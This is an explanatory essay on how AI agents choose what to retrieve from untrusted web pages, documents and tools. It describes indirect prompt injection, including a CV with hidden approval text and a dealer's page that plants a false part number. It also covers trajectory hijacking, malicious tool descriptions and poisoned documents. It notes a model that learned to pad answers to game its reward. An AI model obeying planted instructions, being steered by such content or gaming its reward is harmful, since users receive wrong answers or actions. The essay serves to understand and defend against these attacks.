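# How AI agents choose what to retrieve from sources and tools they cannot trust

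## What it means for an agent to choose its information

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, works towards a goal by using tools such as a search engine, a database or an email account. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) writes that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". People use agents to research questions, write software and handle correspondence. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, some of whom want to change what it does.

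### Context and tool calls

A model's output depends on its training and on its context, the text available to it as it produces that output. The context includes the user's question, the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far and any documents fetched. Including everything is rarely practical. The context has a maximum length, and *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes "context rot", in which models recall the context's contents less accurately as it grows. What goes into the context therefore has to be selected, either before the model starts work or during it.

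A model cannot open a web page by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the form its inputs must take. To use one, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call, with the tool's name and the inputs. Ordinary software then runs the operation and adds the result to the model's context, and the model continues from there. The loop repeats until the model writes a final answer or something else stops it. The model never receives the tool's code, so it has only the description and the result to go on.

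In an example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks about the weather where they are. Claude needs the user's location before it can look up the weather, so it first calls a tool that returns the location, San Francisco, and then calls a weather tool with "San Francisco, CA" as the input.

### Fixed order and free choice

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means answering from passages fetched from a document collection. A plain RAG system runs one search on the user's question, puts the best-matching passages into the context and has the model write one answer. This is fixed-order delivery, in which the developer settles what enters the context, and in what order, before the model reads any of it. In agent-driven retrieval, or receiver-driven selection, the agent chooses each request after reading the results of earlier ones. In agentic RAG, a language model does this by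 calling the search tool itself, as often as it decides to. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in their review of the field, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, distinguish agentic RAG from the plain form by who decides the control flow, meaning the sequence of tool calls and what determines it.

An invented case shows the difference. A repair firm asks, "Is there a recall on the coolant pump we bought last spring?" The contract gives the pump's name but no part number. The supplier's catalogue matches that name to part number CP-2207. The manufacturer's recall notice in a public register lists only "CP-2207" and a range of build dates, without the word "pump".

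Plain RAG compares the firm's question with every passage in the collection and returns, say, the ten closest. These include the contract and the delivery note, which both mention the pump, along with a general page on how recalls work and a few notices about other makers' coolant pumps. The relevant notice shares almost nothing with the question except the word "recall", which appears in every notice in the register. A different search method would not help much. Tang and colleagues note that keyword search is often safer for identifiers than search by meaning, but the query has to contain the identifier, and the firm's question does not. Plain RAG searches only once, and as the review puts it, "a single retrieval cannot recover from a bad first query". With no recall of this pump among the ten passages, the model will probably report that there isn't one.

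An agent can follow the chain:

1. It searches the firm's contracts and finds the pump's full name.
2. It searches the supplier's catalogue for that name and finds CP-2207.
3. It searches the recall register for CP-2207 and finds the notice.
4. It goes back to the delivery note to see whether this pump falls within the build dates.

Nobody could have written the third query without the result of the second.

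However, a developer who expected recall questions could have scripted the same lookups in advance, with a slot for each result. For Tang and colleagues, whether a system is agentic depends on whether the model can change the path based on what it has found. They say explicitly that repeated searching is not enough, since a fixed pipeline can loop too. The script would find this recall, but it would fail if the catalogue listed two pumps under one name, unless the developer had planned for that as well.

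Another mixed form is a fixed pipeline with a gate. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an "enhanced" RAG in which a router first decides whether a question needs a search at all. The router compares the question with stored examples of questions that do and do not belong, and skips the search for the ones that don't. Other fixed modules reword the query and re-rank the results. The router does make a choice, but before any evidence has come in. It would let the coolant pump question through, and the search would have the same trouble as before, because no rewording can supply a part number that the system has not yet seen.

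Developers also combine the two approaches. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, loads a project's notes file at the start and then searches for other files as it needs them. The guide describes a trade-off between speed and flexibility, since exploring during the task is slower than reading prepared material. Even an agent that chooses its own searches usually works within limits someone else sets. Ferrazzi and colleagues' agent could only search or answer, and the search loop on Anthropic's servers pauses after a maximum number of rounds.

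| Form | Whether to search | What to ask | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | Always | The user's question | After one search |
| Pipeline with a gate | A router decides, before any reading | The user's question, perhaps reworded | After one search |
| Scripted chain | Always | A template that earlier results fill in | At the end of the script |
| Preloading plus search | The developer picks the opening documents, the model decides on the rest | The model decides | The model decides, within a limit |
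| Agentic RAG | The model decides | The model decides | The model decides, within a limit |

### One hostile page

So far every source has been honest. An untrusted source is a page, document, database or tool whose content someone other than the user or operator can write or alter. The supplier's catalogue was untrusted by that definition, and so is most of the web. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) lists some of the ways an attacker can plant content, such as editing a wiki page, uploading a file to a shared repository or compromising a data source further upstream.

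Suppose a dealer with a warehouse full of CP-2207 pumps publishes a page claiming that the manufacturer has renumbered the part as CP-2290. Such a claim would be ordinary. Aircraft engine maker Lycoming's *SSP-499C Numerical Parts History* (2023) records which part numbers have replaced which, and it includes a warning that fitting older parts without knowing their history could leave an aircraft unairworthy. An agent that ignored renumbering would miss real recalls, so the agent searches the register for CP-2290, finds nothing, and tells the firm that its pump is fine.

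A hostile source can corrupt four different things, and a defence against one may do nothing for the others.

It can corrupt the facts. The renumbering is false, and a model that treats it as true will reason correctly to a wrong answer. A poisoned document is one that somebody has planted or edited to lead an agent that reads it to the attacker's conclusion. Plain RAG is also exposed to this if the document ranks among the retrieved passages. The damage doesn't require an attacker. In one of Korn's test conditions, a naturally written passage contradicts the correct answer. He uses it as a stand-in for the outdated documents, wrong entries and conflicting policy versions that firms accumulate anyway.

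Retrieved content can also corrupt the instructions the model seems to receive. The dealer's page might contain a line, perhaps invisible to a human visitor, directing the model to report the pump as safe or to send the contract to an outside address. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone places instructions in content the model may retrieve, hoping the model will obey them. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the concept and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. David C gives a simpler example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Recruitment software asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in his CV that directs the model to approve him.

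Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because nothing guarantees that they won't treat retrieved text as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes the user's request and the fetched page as ending up "glued together" in one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text that a visitor typed into a web form could run as a database command. Parameterised queries fix this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the visitor's text as a command. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a similarly complete fix.

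Deleting every command from the dealer's page would leave the renumbering claim in place, because the claim is not a command. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, separate injected instructions from what they call judgment manipulation, where content distorts a decision without ordering anything. Their example is a paper under review that describes itself as widely regarded by experts as the best in its field. They also state a condition that a sound agent should meet. Let q be the user's request, d the untrusted data that the agent has to read, and J(q, d) its decision. If someone adds content δ that would not change a correct reasoner's answer, the decision should stay the same:

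J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

The condition works for the boastful paper, because praising a paper doesn't change its merits. It is harder to apply to the pump example. A correct reasoner who reads a real renumbering notice *should* change the search, so whether δ counts as irrelevant depends on whether the notice is true, which the agent doesn't know.

The third thing at risk is the agent's next question, which plain RAG doesn't have because it doesn't choose further searches based on what it retrieves. Trajectory hijacking means using retrieved content to change what the agent searches for next, and this is how the dealer's page misleads the agent. Someone who checked only the last source behind the answer would find nothing wrong with it, because the register is genuine and its empty result for CP-2290 is accurate. Greshake and colleagues saw an early sign of this in 2023, when a model that had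 read an injected prompt ran further searches for evidence to support it, though they allowed that follow-up questions from the user might have prompted those searches.

Finally, the description an agent uses to choose a source can be false. According to Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude*, the model decides when to call a tool based on the user's request and the tool's description. The dealer could therefore publish a "recall lookup" tool, describe its data as official and up to date, and get the model to call it instead of the public register before the model has seen any output from either. Qu and colleagues cite a campaign in which attackers filled a public marketplace for agent add-ons with malicious ones that posed as ordinary wallet, trading and productivity tools. Files can mislead an agent in the same way. Anthropic's guide notes that file names, folder names and timestamps help an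 agent judge what is worth opening, and a person who can plant a file can usually choose its name.

### Authenticity and truth

An obvious remedy is to have sources sign what they publish. A digital signature is a code that the author computes from the content with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the content and that nobody has changed it since. This check establishes the content's authenticity, but no calculation on the text and the key can determine whether the content is true.

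Authenticity is still useful. If the pump's manufacturer signed its list of renumbered parts, and the agent accepted renumbering claims only with that signature, the dealer could no longer pass off his page as the manufacturer's. But a valid signature doesn't show that the content is true. The supplier could sign a catalogue containing the false number to avoid taking the pumps back, and the signature would still be valid. A signature on the boastful paper would also be valid, because its authors did write it.

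Even honest documents go out of date. Lycoming's parts history replaced a June 2003 edition and added the number changes up to May 2012. In 2012, a signed copy of the 2003 edition would pass every authenticity test but lack almost nine years of changes. A signature also covers everything in the file, including any instructions to the model. The agent must still decide which sources to accept on which subjects, and as of what date.

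### Protection or exposure

There is a decent argument that choosing protects the agent. Korn points out that an agent can reword its query and look for corroboration, which amounts to an informal majority vote across sources. One poisoned document then has to outweigh whatever else the agent finds. (The vote is worth less than it looks if three of the pages copied their claim from the fourth.)

The same freedom can also make an agent easier to attack. Against plain RAG, an attacker needs a document to rank well for one query. An agent that searches six times gives the attacker six chances to get a page read, and a page it reads at the second step can shape the wording of the next four queries. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) assert in *KidnapRAG* that repeated searching and reasoning makes an agent more robust to naive poisoning but also opens a new line of attack through the sequence of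 searches.

In the coolant pump case, the agent finds the recall notice despite the dealer's efforts if it looks up both numbers in the register, but misses it if it drops the old number. Plain RAG was likely to miss the recall whether or not the dealer published anything, so being unaffected by his page is not a reason to prefer it. A fair comparison has to measure how often each system is right with no attacker present. It then has to test both on the same hostile sources, to see whether the freedom to choose more often leads an agent back to the truth or gives the attacker more decisions to influence.

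## How agents decide when to search, what to ask and when to stop

An agent that chooses its own reading faces the same decision after every result. It can search again, in which case it needs a query, or it can stop and answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark that tests research agents on misleading evidence, has a compact way to write this down. Let H_t be the history after t searches: the question, the queries so far and all the text that came back. The agent's policy π turns that history into the next move u_t, which is either a query from the set Q of possible queries or a stop:

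u_t ~ π(· | H_t), with u_t ∈ Q ∪ {stop}

The agent may make at most B searches. A planted false claim changes the history but not the policy π. A source can therefore influence a decision only through the part of the history that the decision depends on, and different mechanisms depend on quite different parts.

### Writing down what is missing

The simplest mechanism is to have the model write out its reasoning before each step. *ReAct* (2022) introduced this pattern, which a developer can set up with a prompt, without training the model. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes how it fits into the ordinary tool-call loop. Before each action, the model writes a "thought" about what it knows and what it still needs. The run ends when the model chooses a "finish" action with an answer or reaches a limit on rounds.

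In the coolant pump case, the agent might notice that the contract gives a name but no part number, and base its next query on that.

The 2022 tests of ReAct used HotpotQA, a set of questions that each combine facts from two Wikipedia articles, and FEVER, a set of claims to verify. ReAct beat models that acted without writing thoughts, but it was only about level with models that reasoned from memory and never searched. Combining ReAct with reasoning from memory gave the best results.

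Those models are obsolete, but developers still use the loop. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, built a web research agent on it. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, ran Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models in a shared ReAct harness. (The harness, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define it, is the code around a model that builds its prompts and calls its tools.)

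The signal here is the thought that the model writes after reading the latest result, so a source can influence that thought directly. A model that has just read the dealer's claim about a new part number will probably decide to look up that number.

### Probability thresholds, special tokens and routers

Three methods from 2023 and 2024 use more compact signals. They are history as complete systems, but their ideas are still around.

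FLARE (2023) uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token it writes. A low probability suggests that the model is guessing. Tang and colleagues describe a system that writes sentence by sentence and searches when the model is unsure of the next one. The model first drafts the sentence. If every token in the draft clears a threshold θ, the sentence stands. Otherwise the system uses the draft to form a query, and the model rewrites the sentence with the results in its context. The condition for searching is:

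min p(w_i | context) < θ, taken over the tokens w_i of the draft

If the model drafts "the pump's part number is CP-1180" and the digits have low probabilities, FLARE searches. Tang and colleagues group FLARE with fixed pipelines because the developer writes this rule in advance. FLARE needs access to the token probabilities, which some providers don't expose.

A source can influence these probabilities, because each one depends on everything already in the context. After reading that CP-2207 is now CP-2290, the model would probably write "CP-2290" with high confidence. So a clearly stated falsehood could prevent the search that would have exposed it.

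Self-RAG (2023) trains the model to write special tokens that record its judgments about whether it needs to search, whether a retrieved passage is relevant and whether the passage supports what the model has written. Tang and colleagues describe it as an early step towards agentic retrieval because it moved part of the control from the pipeline to the model. Van Duijn and colleagues list it under adaptive retrieval in their textbook.

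The first judgment of need comes before any text is retrieved, so no source can affect it. Sources can affect the judgments of relevance and support. The dealer's page would pass both, because it is relevant to the question and fully supports the sentence "CP-2207 is now CP-2290". Support here means that the answer agrees with the passage, so a false passage can fully support a false answer.

Before retrieving anything, Adaptive-RAG (2024) uses a trained classifier to sort each question by difficulty. The model answers trivial questions without searching, searches once for simple ones, and searches in several rounds for complex ones. The routers in current pipelines, such as the one Ferrazzi and colleagues describe, work on the same principle.

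The classifier relies on the wording of the question, which no source can influence unless the user has pasted in a source's text. But it can't use retrieved evidence either, and it could easily mistake the coolant pump question for a simple one and allow it too few searches. Tang and colleagues point out that a routing mistake gives no visible sign. The answer is just weaker, and finding out why would mean running the route that the system didn't take. When a question goes to several rounds, the later searches are as exposed to influence from sources as any others.

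### Learning to search by trial and error

A developer can also train the whole policy. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Search-R1* with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the successful behaviour more likely.

The loop resembles ReAct. The prompt tells the model to reason each time it gets new information, and to enclose any query in one pair of markers and its final answer in another. The prompt allows any number of searches. When the model closes a query, software pauses it, runs the search, and inserts the results between a third pair of markers, and the model continues writing. If the model produces neither a query nor an answer, the software inserts a line saying that the action was incorrect and should be rethought. The run ends when the model gives an answer or reaches the maximum number of actions.

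Training maximises the following quantity:

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the question, y is the full text of the run including the search results, and r is the reward. The second term penalises the trained model π_θ for drifting away from a reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. The reward depends only on the final answer:

r(x, y) = EM(a_pred, a_gold)

EM (exact match) equals 1 if the model's answer matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. *ReSearch* (2025) uses a similar reward but gives partial credit for overlapping words and also rewards the model for following the required format.

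Jin and colleagues tried two training algorithms, of which GRPO is the easier to follow. The model attempts the same question several times, and each attempt's reward is compared with the average. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and two of five attempts are right, the average is 0.4, so each right attempt is 0.6 above it and each wrong one 0.4 below. Training then makes the text of the right attempts more likely. Because the reward comes only at the end, this applies to all the text the model wrote in a successful attempt, including any pointless searches.

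There is a complication, which is that much of the text in y came from the search engine. Training on all of it would push the model towards writing search results, a job it never has to do. *R-Search* (2025) gives the reason as noise in the training signal and a mismatch with the intended objective. Jin and colleagues therefore mask the retrieved tokens. Each token y_t gets a weight I(y_t), which is 1 if the model wrote it and 0 if the search engine supplied it, and the loss is an average over the model's own tokens:

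loss = Σ I(y_t) · loss_t / Σ I(y_t)

*R-Search* masks the raw search results during training but still trains the model on the extracts it writes from them. *SSRL* (2025) found that masking helped even when the model had made up the "retrieved" text itself, so the benefit does not come only from excluding text the model didn't write.

Masking only excludes retrieved text from what the model learns to write. The text stays in the context, where the model reads it before choosing the next query, so masking is not a security measure.

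Jin and colleagues report that this training brought relative improvements of 41% and 20% over RAG baselines for two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model. But suppose two runs on the pump question both correctly conclude that there is a recall. One agent found the notice in the register and compared the build dates with the delivery note, while the other copied the answer from an anonymous forum post. Both get a reward of 1. An agent that checked everything and reported that its sources conflict would get 0. The policy is never rewarded for finding out who published a page, looking for a second source, admitting doubt or saving searches.

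A habit of checking could still develop if it led to more right answers during training. That seems unlikely for Search-R1, because its search tool draws on a stored copy of Wikipedia, according to *InfoAgent*, and few pages there are written to deceive an agent. A check would use up one of the allowed actions and would rarely change the score.

Adding more to the reward creates new problems. *MaskSearch* (2025) rewarded a model for how much of the reference answer appeared in its response, and the model learned to pad its responses with irrelevant text. When the developers penalised length, the model listed several candidate answers instead. Having another model grade the answers worked much better.

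More recent methods also reward individual steps. Tang and colleagues note that a reward on the final answer can't show which searches were useful. They write that HiPRAG rewards parts of the search process, IGPO rewards each turn for the information it gains, and TeaRAG also takes efficiency into account. As they describe them, these rewards concern usefulness and efficiency, and a page can be useful in training without giving the model any practice at spotting a forgery.

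Developers have also made the training questions harder. *InfoAgent* replaces names and dates with vaguer descriptions, such as "a famous physicist" for "Albert Einstein", and its questions take 20.3 tool calls on average. After training on another model's successful searches, its model scored 4.7% on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 15.3%. These questions are hard because the clues are vague, not because of planted evidence.

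A learned policy can draw on the entire history, so a source can influence all of its decisions. Developers also have no single threshold or rule to inspect.

### Choosing from a catalogue

An agent can look through a list of search results and open only some of them. InfoAgent's search tool, for example, returns titles, addresses and snippets of up to 128 tokens, and its browse tool opens a chosen page and returns a longer passage.

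The agent uses a page's title and snippet to decide whether to open it. Ordinary search engines supply an extract of about 20 words, which the developers found gave too little information, so they have a language model write a fuller snippet from the page's most relevant passages. The page's owner controls both the title and those passages. The browse tool also uses the title to select which part of the page to return, so the owner's choice of title could affect both whether the agent opens the page and what it reads there.

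Wu (2026), in *Knowledge-as-Skill*, applies catalogue-first reading to an organisation's whole document collection. The agent narrows its search in stages:

1. It sees the name and a short description of each available knowledge base.
2. If one seems relevant, it opens a guide to the collection's scope, exclusions and stopping conditions.
3. It reads an index with a link and a one-sentence description for each document or folder.
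4. It reads a document's header, which gives its type, title and description, and can also list its original sources, who verified it and when it will go out of date.
5. It opens the full text, follows another index entry, or stops because the question is out of scope.

One advantage is that the agent can see what exists. When an ordinary search finds nothing, the agent can't easily tell whether the information is missing or the query was bad. The expiry date could also have helped an agent avoid the superseded edition of Lycoming's parts history.

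Wu tested the design on 200 expert-written customer-support questions, with a collection of 6,221 help articles and a limit of 15 turns. He compared the results with published ones for Corpus2Skill, a similar system that builds its catalogue automatically. Wu's agent scored higher on factual accuracy (0.889 against 0.767) and covered more of the needed content (0.816 against 0.708), but it also read more irrelevant material and took more turns on average (4.0 against 2.4). The two studies used different models and prompts, and Wu didn't run a plain RAG system for comparison, so the catalogue may not have caused the improvement. He treats the figures as a hypothesis to test.

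Whether a source can influence these signals depends on who writes the catalogue. In Wu's design the organisation maintains it, though he acknowledges that descriptions may be incomplete or biased. The "verified by" entry is only text in the document's header, so anyone who can edit the document could fill it in. On the open web, publishers mostly describe their own pages.

### Asking in batches

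Lin and colleagues tested a more structured way of choosing questions. In most of their benchmark's 656 cases, an agent must look up records before deciding whether to take an action such as issuing a refund. To succeed under the strict measure, the agent must first establish the necessary evidence and then do exactly the right thing, so an agent that refunds the right charge without checking it fails.

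In the procedure, called SCGR-Select, the agent lists unresolved questions whose answers could change what it does. It submits one to three of them at a time as queries, each with a tool and its inputs. Software runs the queries in order and stores the answers in a ledger. A query that depends on a new answer must wait for a later batch. Before acting, the agent labels each condition as supported, missing or violated, and cites the ledger entries behind the label. The software checks that those entries exist, but only the agent judges whether they support the action.

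The effect varied a great deal between models. Lin and colleagues ran four of them on all 570 interactive cases:

| Model | Success without batches | Success with batches | Single-action cases | Cases with interdependent actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 62.1% | 73.7% | 58.8% → 78.6% | 53.8% → 65.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.7% | 58.1% | 52.7% → 74.0% | 64.4% → 32.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 28.6% | 25.8% | 32.1% → 27.5% | 34.1% → 26.5% |
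| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6% | 53.5% | 60.3% → 66.4% | 65.9% → 39.4% |

Three of the four models did better when there was a single action to take, but only Qwen improved overall. GPT's loss may come partly from the 11% of its runs with batches that never finished. Lin and colleagues conclude that structured selection alone does not ensure success.

A variant called SCGR-EG did improve all ten combinations of model and harness, by between 0.3 and 16.2 percentage points, though most of the gains were around one point or less. In cases with several actions, its software gathers records automatically instead of leaving every choice to the model. It also organises the evidence differently, so automatic gathering may not account for all of the improvement.

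The signals are the agent's list of open questions and its labels for the answers. A false record could lead the agent to wrongly label an answer "supported". Batching may offer a little protection, because the agent fixes all the inputs for a batch before running any of it. A hostile first answer therefore can't affect later queries in that batch, though it could still affect the next one. Lin and colleagues did not test the procedure against an attacker.

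### Running out of budget or having enough evidence

The usual stopping rule is a limit on the number of searches. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) reports that Search-R1 answered 18.5% of 200 questions correctly with no searches, 34.0% with one, 43.0% with two, 46.0% with three and 47.0% with four. A single limit for every question will therefore cut some off too early and waste searches on others. A source can't alter the search count, but it can make the agent use up its searches on useless leads.

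Search-R1 often kept searching too long when it was left to decide when to stop. It could already have given the right answer before 27.3% of its 523 searches. On ten of the 200 questions, it had the right answer at some point but kept searching and ended with a wrong one. A perfect stopping rule would have raised accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%, but finding that rule required knowing the answers.

Other evidence suggests that agents stop too soon. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a benchmark called SeekBench, in which search agents trained with reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Both findings can be true because a model may know an answer from training before it has read anything that establishes it.

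Stopping early is clearly a problem when agents are deciding on actions rather than answers. Lin and colleagues tested ten combinations, which quit before finishing the investigation in 21.7% to 62.9% of cases where the right outcome was to investigate and then do nothing. In single-action cases where they tried to act, they did so before the evidence was complete 37.0% to 66.9% of the time. When they acted with complete evidence, nine of the ten succeeded at least 93% of the time.

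One remedy is to judge sufficiency fact by fact. *LENS* (2026), a system for searching raw documents, gives each of the K facts that a question requires its own score, GLR, for how clearly the system has located it. The search ends when the lowest score passes a threshold or the budget runs out:

min GLR_t^(j) > β(t, δ) · γ(I), taken over the facts j = 1, …, K

The factor γ(I) makes the test stricter for comparisons and calculations than for simple lookups. In the pump case, the agent would need the part number, the notice and the build dates, and strong results on two of them could not make up for a weak result on the third. But the score measures confidence about where a fact is in the documents, not whether it is true, so a false part number clearly listed on the dealer's page would still score well.

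Lin and colleagues measured how much a record can change an agent's judgment of its evidence. They took cases in which acting was correct and changed one field so that it no longer was. The share of runs in which three agents acted fell by 54.5 to 70.0 percentage points. This was the right response, but it means that anyone able to edit such a field could also make agents less likely to act. Missing records had less influence than contradictory ones in their tests, and the agents still acted about half the time when a decisive record was unavailable. Oddly, they acted less often when the requester assured them that someone had checked the missing record and found it satisfactory.

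An agent may keep searching even after correctly judging that its results are useless. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that they could make fail by replacing its results with unrelated paragraphs. After each result, they asked the model, on a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. Where they recorded these judgments, the models called the failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents each stopped and answered on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on one question out of 284. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it was right on 114 of the 284.

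They also tested whether agents stopped because useless results had accumulated. At a given step, they took the probability of answering when every result so far had been useless, and subtracted the probability when the latest result was useless but an earlier one had been useful. An agent that stops for this reason should have a positive difference. For the four open models without help, the difference ranged from −0.11 to −0.02.

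Giving the agents more information mostly changed when they answered. When Zhang and colleagues stated the budget, the smaller models tended to answer on their last permitted action. Doubling the budget moved the typical answer from the eighth action to the sixteenth, with no gain in success. Stating a stopping rule in the prompt only partly worked, and smaller models that were shown a running count of useless results didn't use it to decide when to stop. Despite its training, Search-R1 still searched to the end of its budget on 45% of questions when its tool was failing. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that, unprompted, based its decision to stop partly on the evidence.

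The fix that worked was to let the harness decide when to stop. Once the agent had judged five consecutive results useless, the harness removed every option except answering. Every model then succeeded more often with a failing tool, and doubling the budget no longer delayed the answer. The researchers chose five for tools that recover after at most three failures, so other tools would need a different number.

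The enforced rule still relies on the agent's judgments, which a hostile source could exploit. The count resets whenever a result seems useful, so an occasional plausible page could keep the agent searching until its budget ran out. Five pages of obvious rubbish would instead make the agent answer from memory, and its answer about a recent recall would probably be out of date.

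## Theory: what choosing questions gains, and how many lies it can bear

Every search uses resources, so an agent has to judge whether each one is worth making. Decision theory has a standard way to do this, which *Value of Information* (2026) applies to language-model agents that can ask people questions. The paper credits the underlying idea to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961).

### What a request is worth

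The value of a request q is the average improvement in the agent's decision once it has the answer, minus the cost of asking:

V(q) = E_y[max_a E(U(a) | y)] − max_a E(U(a)) − c

Here y is a possible answer, a is an action the agent could take, U(a) is how well that action turns out, and c is the cost of the request. The first term is how well the agent expects to do if it sees the answer and then takes the best action, averaged over the answers it might get. The second term is how well it expects to do if it takes the best action without asking. The agent makes the request with the highest value and stops when no request has a value above zero.

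In the coolant pump example, with invented numbers, replacing the pump costs 30. Running a recalled pump costs 100 on average, and running a sound one costs nothing extra. The agent thinks there is a 40% chance of a recall. Without a lookup, running the pump has an expected cost of 40, so the firm should replace it for 30. With an honest lookup, the firm replaces the pump only if there is a recall, and its expected cost falls from 30 to 12. The lookup saves 18, so if it costs 1, its value is 17.

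If the firm had already decided to scrap the pump, the same lookup would have a value of −1. More generally, *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, what the agent is authorised to do, or the value of its later actions. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that uses this idea to score agents. It turns each decision into an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute how much worse the plan could be if the agent never learns a given fact, and nobody has to judge subjectively whether a question was worth asking.

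The usual calculation looks only one step ahead. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), for example, values a question as if the agent will act as soon as it has the answer. That would be a mistake in the pump case, because the firm can't decide whether to replace the pump from the part number alone. A one-step calculation would give that lookup a value of −1, and the agent would never start the chain. The agent has to value the whole sequence of lookups, and the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

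*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) shows that a request never increases an agent's uncertainty on average, provided the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The paper adds that a particular result can still increase uncertainty, for instance if it is poisoned. A persuasive lie may instead make the agent more certain of something false.

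Suppose the dealer runs a recall lookup that always returns "no recall". An agent that trusts the lookup will keep the pump running, at an expected cost of 40 plus 1 for the lookup. Without the lookup, its expected cost would have been 30, so the agent loses 11 instead of gaining the 17 it expected.

An unreliable source can still be useful if the agent knows how unreliable it is. If a lookup misses a quarter of real recalls but never invents one, the firm's expected cost is 19, which is 11 less than without asking. After subtracting the lookup's cost of 1, its net value is 10. The lookup remains worth its cost until it misses about 61% of recalls. In the dealer's case, the problem is the agent's false belief about the source.

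### Which source to open first

An agent usually has several sources to choose from. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved a version of this choice that he called Pandora's problem. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each containing a reward of uncertain size. She knows the odds for each box and pays a fee to open one. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward found so far.

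Weitzman gives each box a reservation value z. Leaving out delays, it solves

E[max(X − z, 0)] = c

where X is the uncertain reward and c is the fee. If the searcher already held a reward of exactly z, opening the box would only just pay for itself. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of z, and to stop when the best reward so far exceeds the z of every closed box. For a box that pays R with probability p and otherwise nothing, z works out as R − c/p, as long as the box is worth opening on its own.

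Here are two honest sources, A and B, and a dishonest one, C. Each costs 1 to open.

| Source | Reward | Probability | Average reward | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 6.67 |
| B | 6 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.89 |
| C, as advertised | 10 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.00 |
| C, in reality | 10 | 0.05 | 0.5 | −0.50 |

With only A and B available, the searcher should open A first, although its average reward is much lower. If A yields 10, she can stop. If it yields nothing, she opens B. This order earns 5.08 on average after fees. Starting with B earns 4.78 at best, because a reward of 6 is still below A's reservation value, so she usually pays both fees.

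Source C should stay closed. But if its publisher advertises a 50% chance of success, C gets the highest z and the searcher opens it first, which lowers her average earnings from 5.08 to 4.33. The damage is modest because opening one of Weitzman's boxes always reveals its true contents, so false odds can waste at most that box's fee.

A web page's apparent contents can also be false. If C falsely appears to contain 10, the searcher pays 1, gains nothing, and stops without opening A or B. The same happens if an agent calls the dealer's "official" recall lookup because of its description and then believes a false result.

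Weitzman found that z does not depend on how a box's probabilities are distributed below z. Only the chance of a high reward matters, because an agent opens a box early in the hope of ending the search. A dishonest publisher can exploit this by advertising a 3% chance of a reward of 50, which gives a z of 16.7, well above the others. An agent that opens the source and finds nothing has little reason to suspect a lie.

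Even with honest sources, the rule fails if the searcher can open only some of the boxes, as is normal for an agent with a search budget. If she could open only one, she should choose B, which earns 4.4 on average against 2 for A. Weitzman also assumes that the rewards are independent, and says that the best strategy could be very complicated if they were not. An agent's sources are rarely independent. In the pump example, the catalogue matters mainly because it makes the register useful.

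Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, tested whether a language model can follow this sort of rule. They gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 100 puzzles with three boxes, one of which held a prize. The model could commit to a box or check one first, which multiplied the eventual prize by a known factor γ, less than 1. The best policy is to commit once a box's probability exceeds γ, and otherwise to check the likeliest box. The model followed this policy in 94% of puzzles when the prompt gave the probabilities and in 23% when it didn't. Some of that gap was inevitable, since the policy depends on the probabilities. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, the model followed the policy in only 20% of puzzles even when given the probabilities.

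In real searches, nobody gives the agent the probabilities. For a set of questions about obscure facts, Ding and colleagues asked the model how confident it was of answering without a search, and corrected its replies using past results. They scored the model on right answers, discounted for searching. Giving it the corrected figures raised its score only from 0.283 to 0.293, while always searching scored 0.213 and never searching scored 0.226. So the model can apply a search rule quite well, but it depends on whoever supplies the probabilities, and on the open web that is often the publisher.

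### A game of questions with a liar

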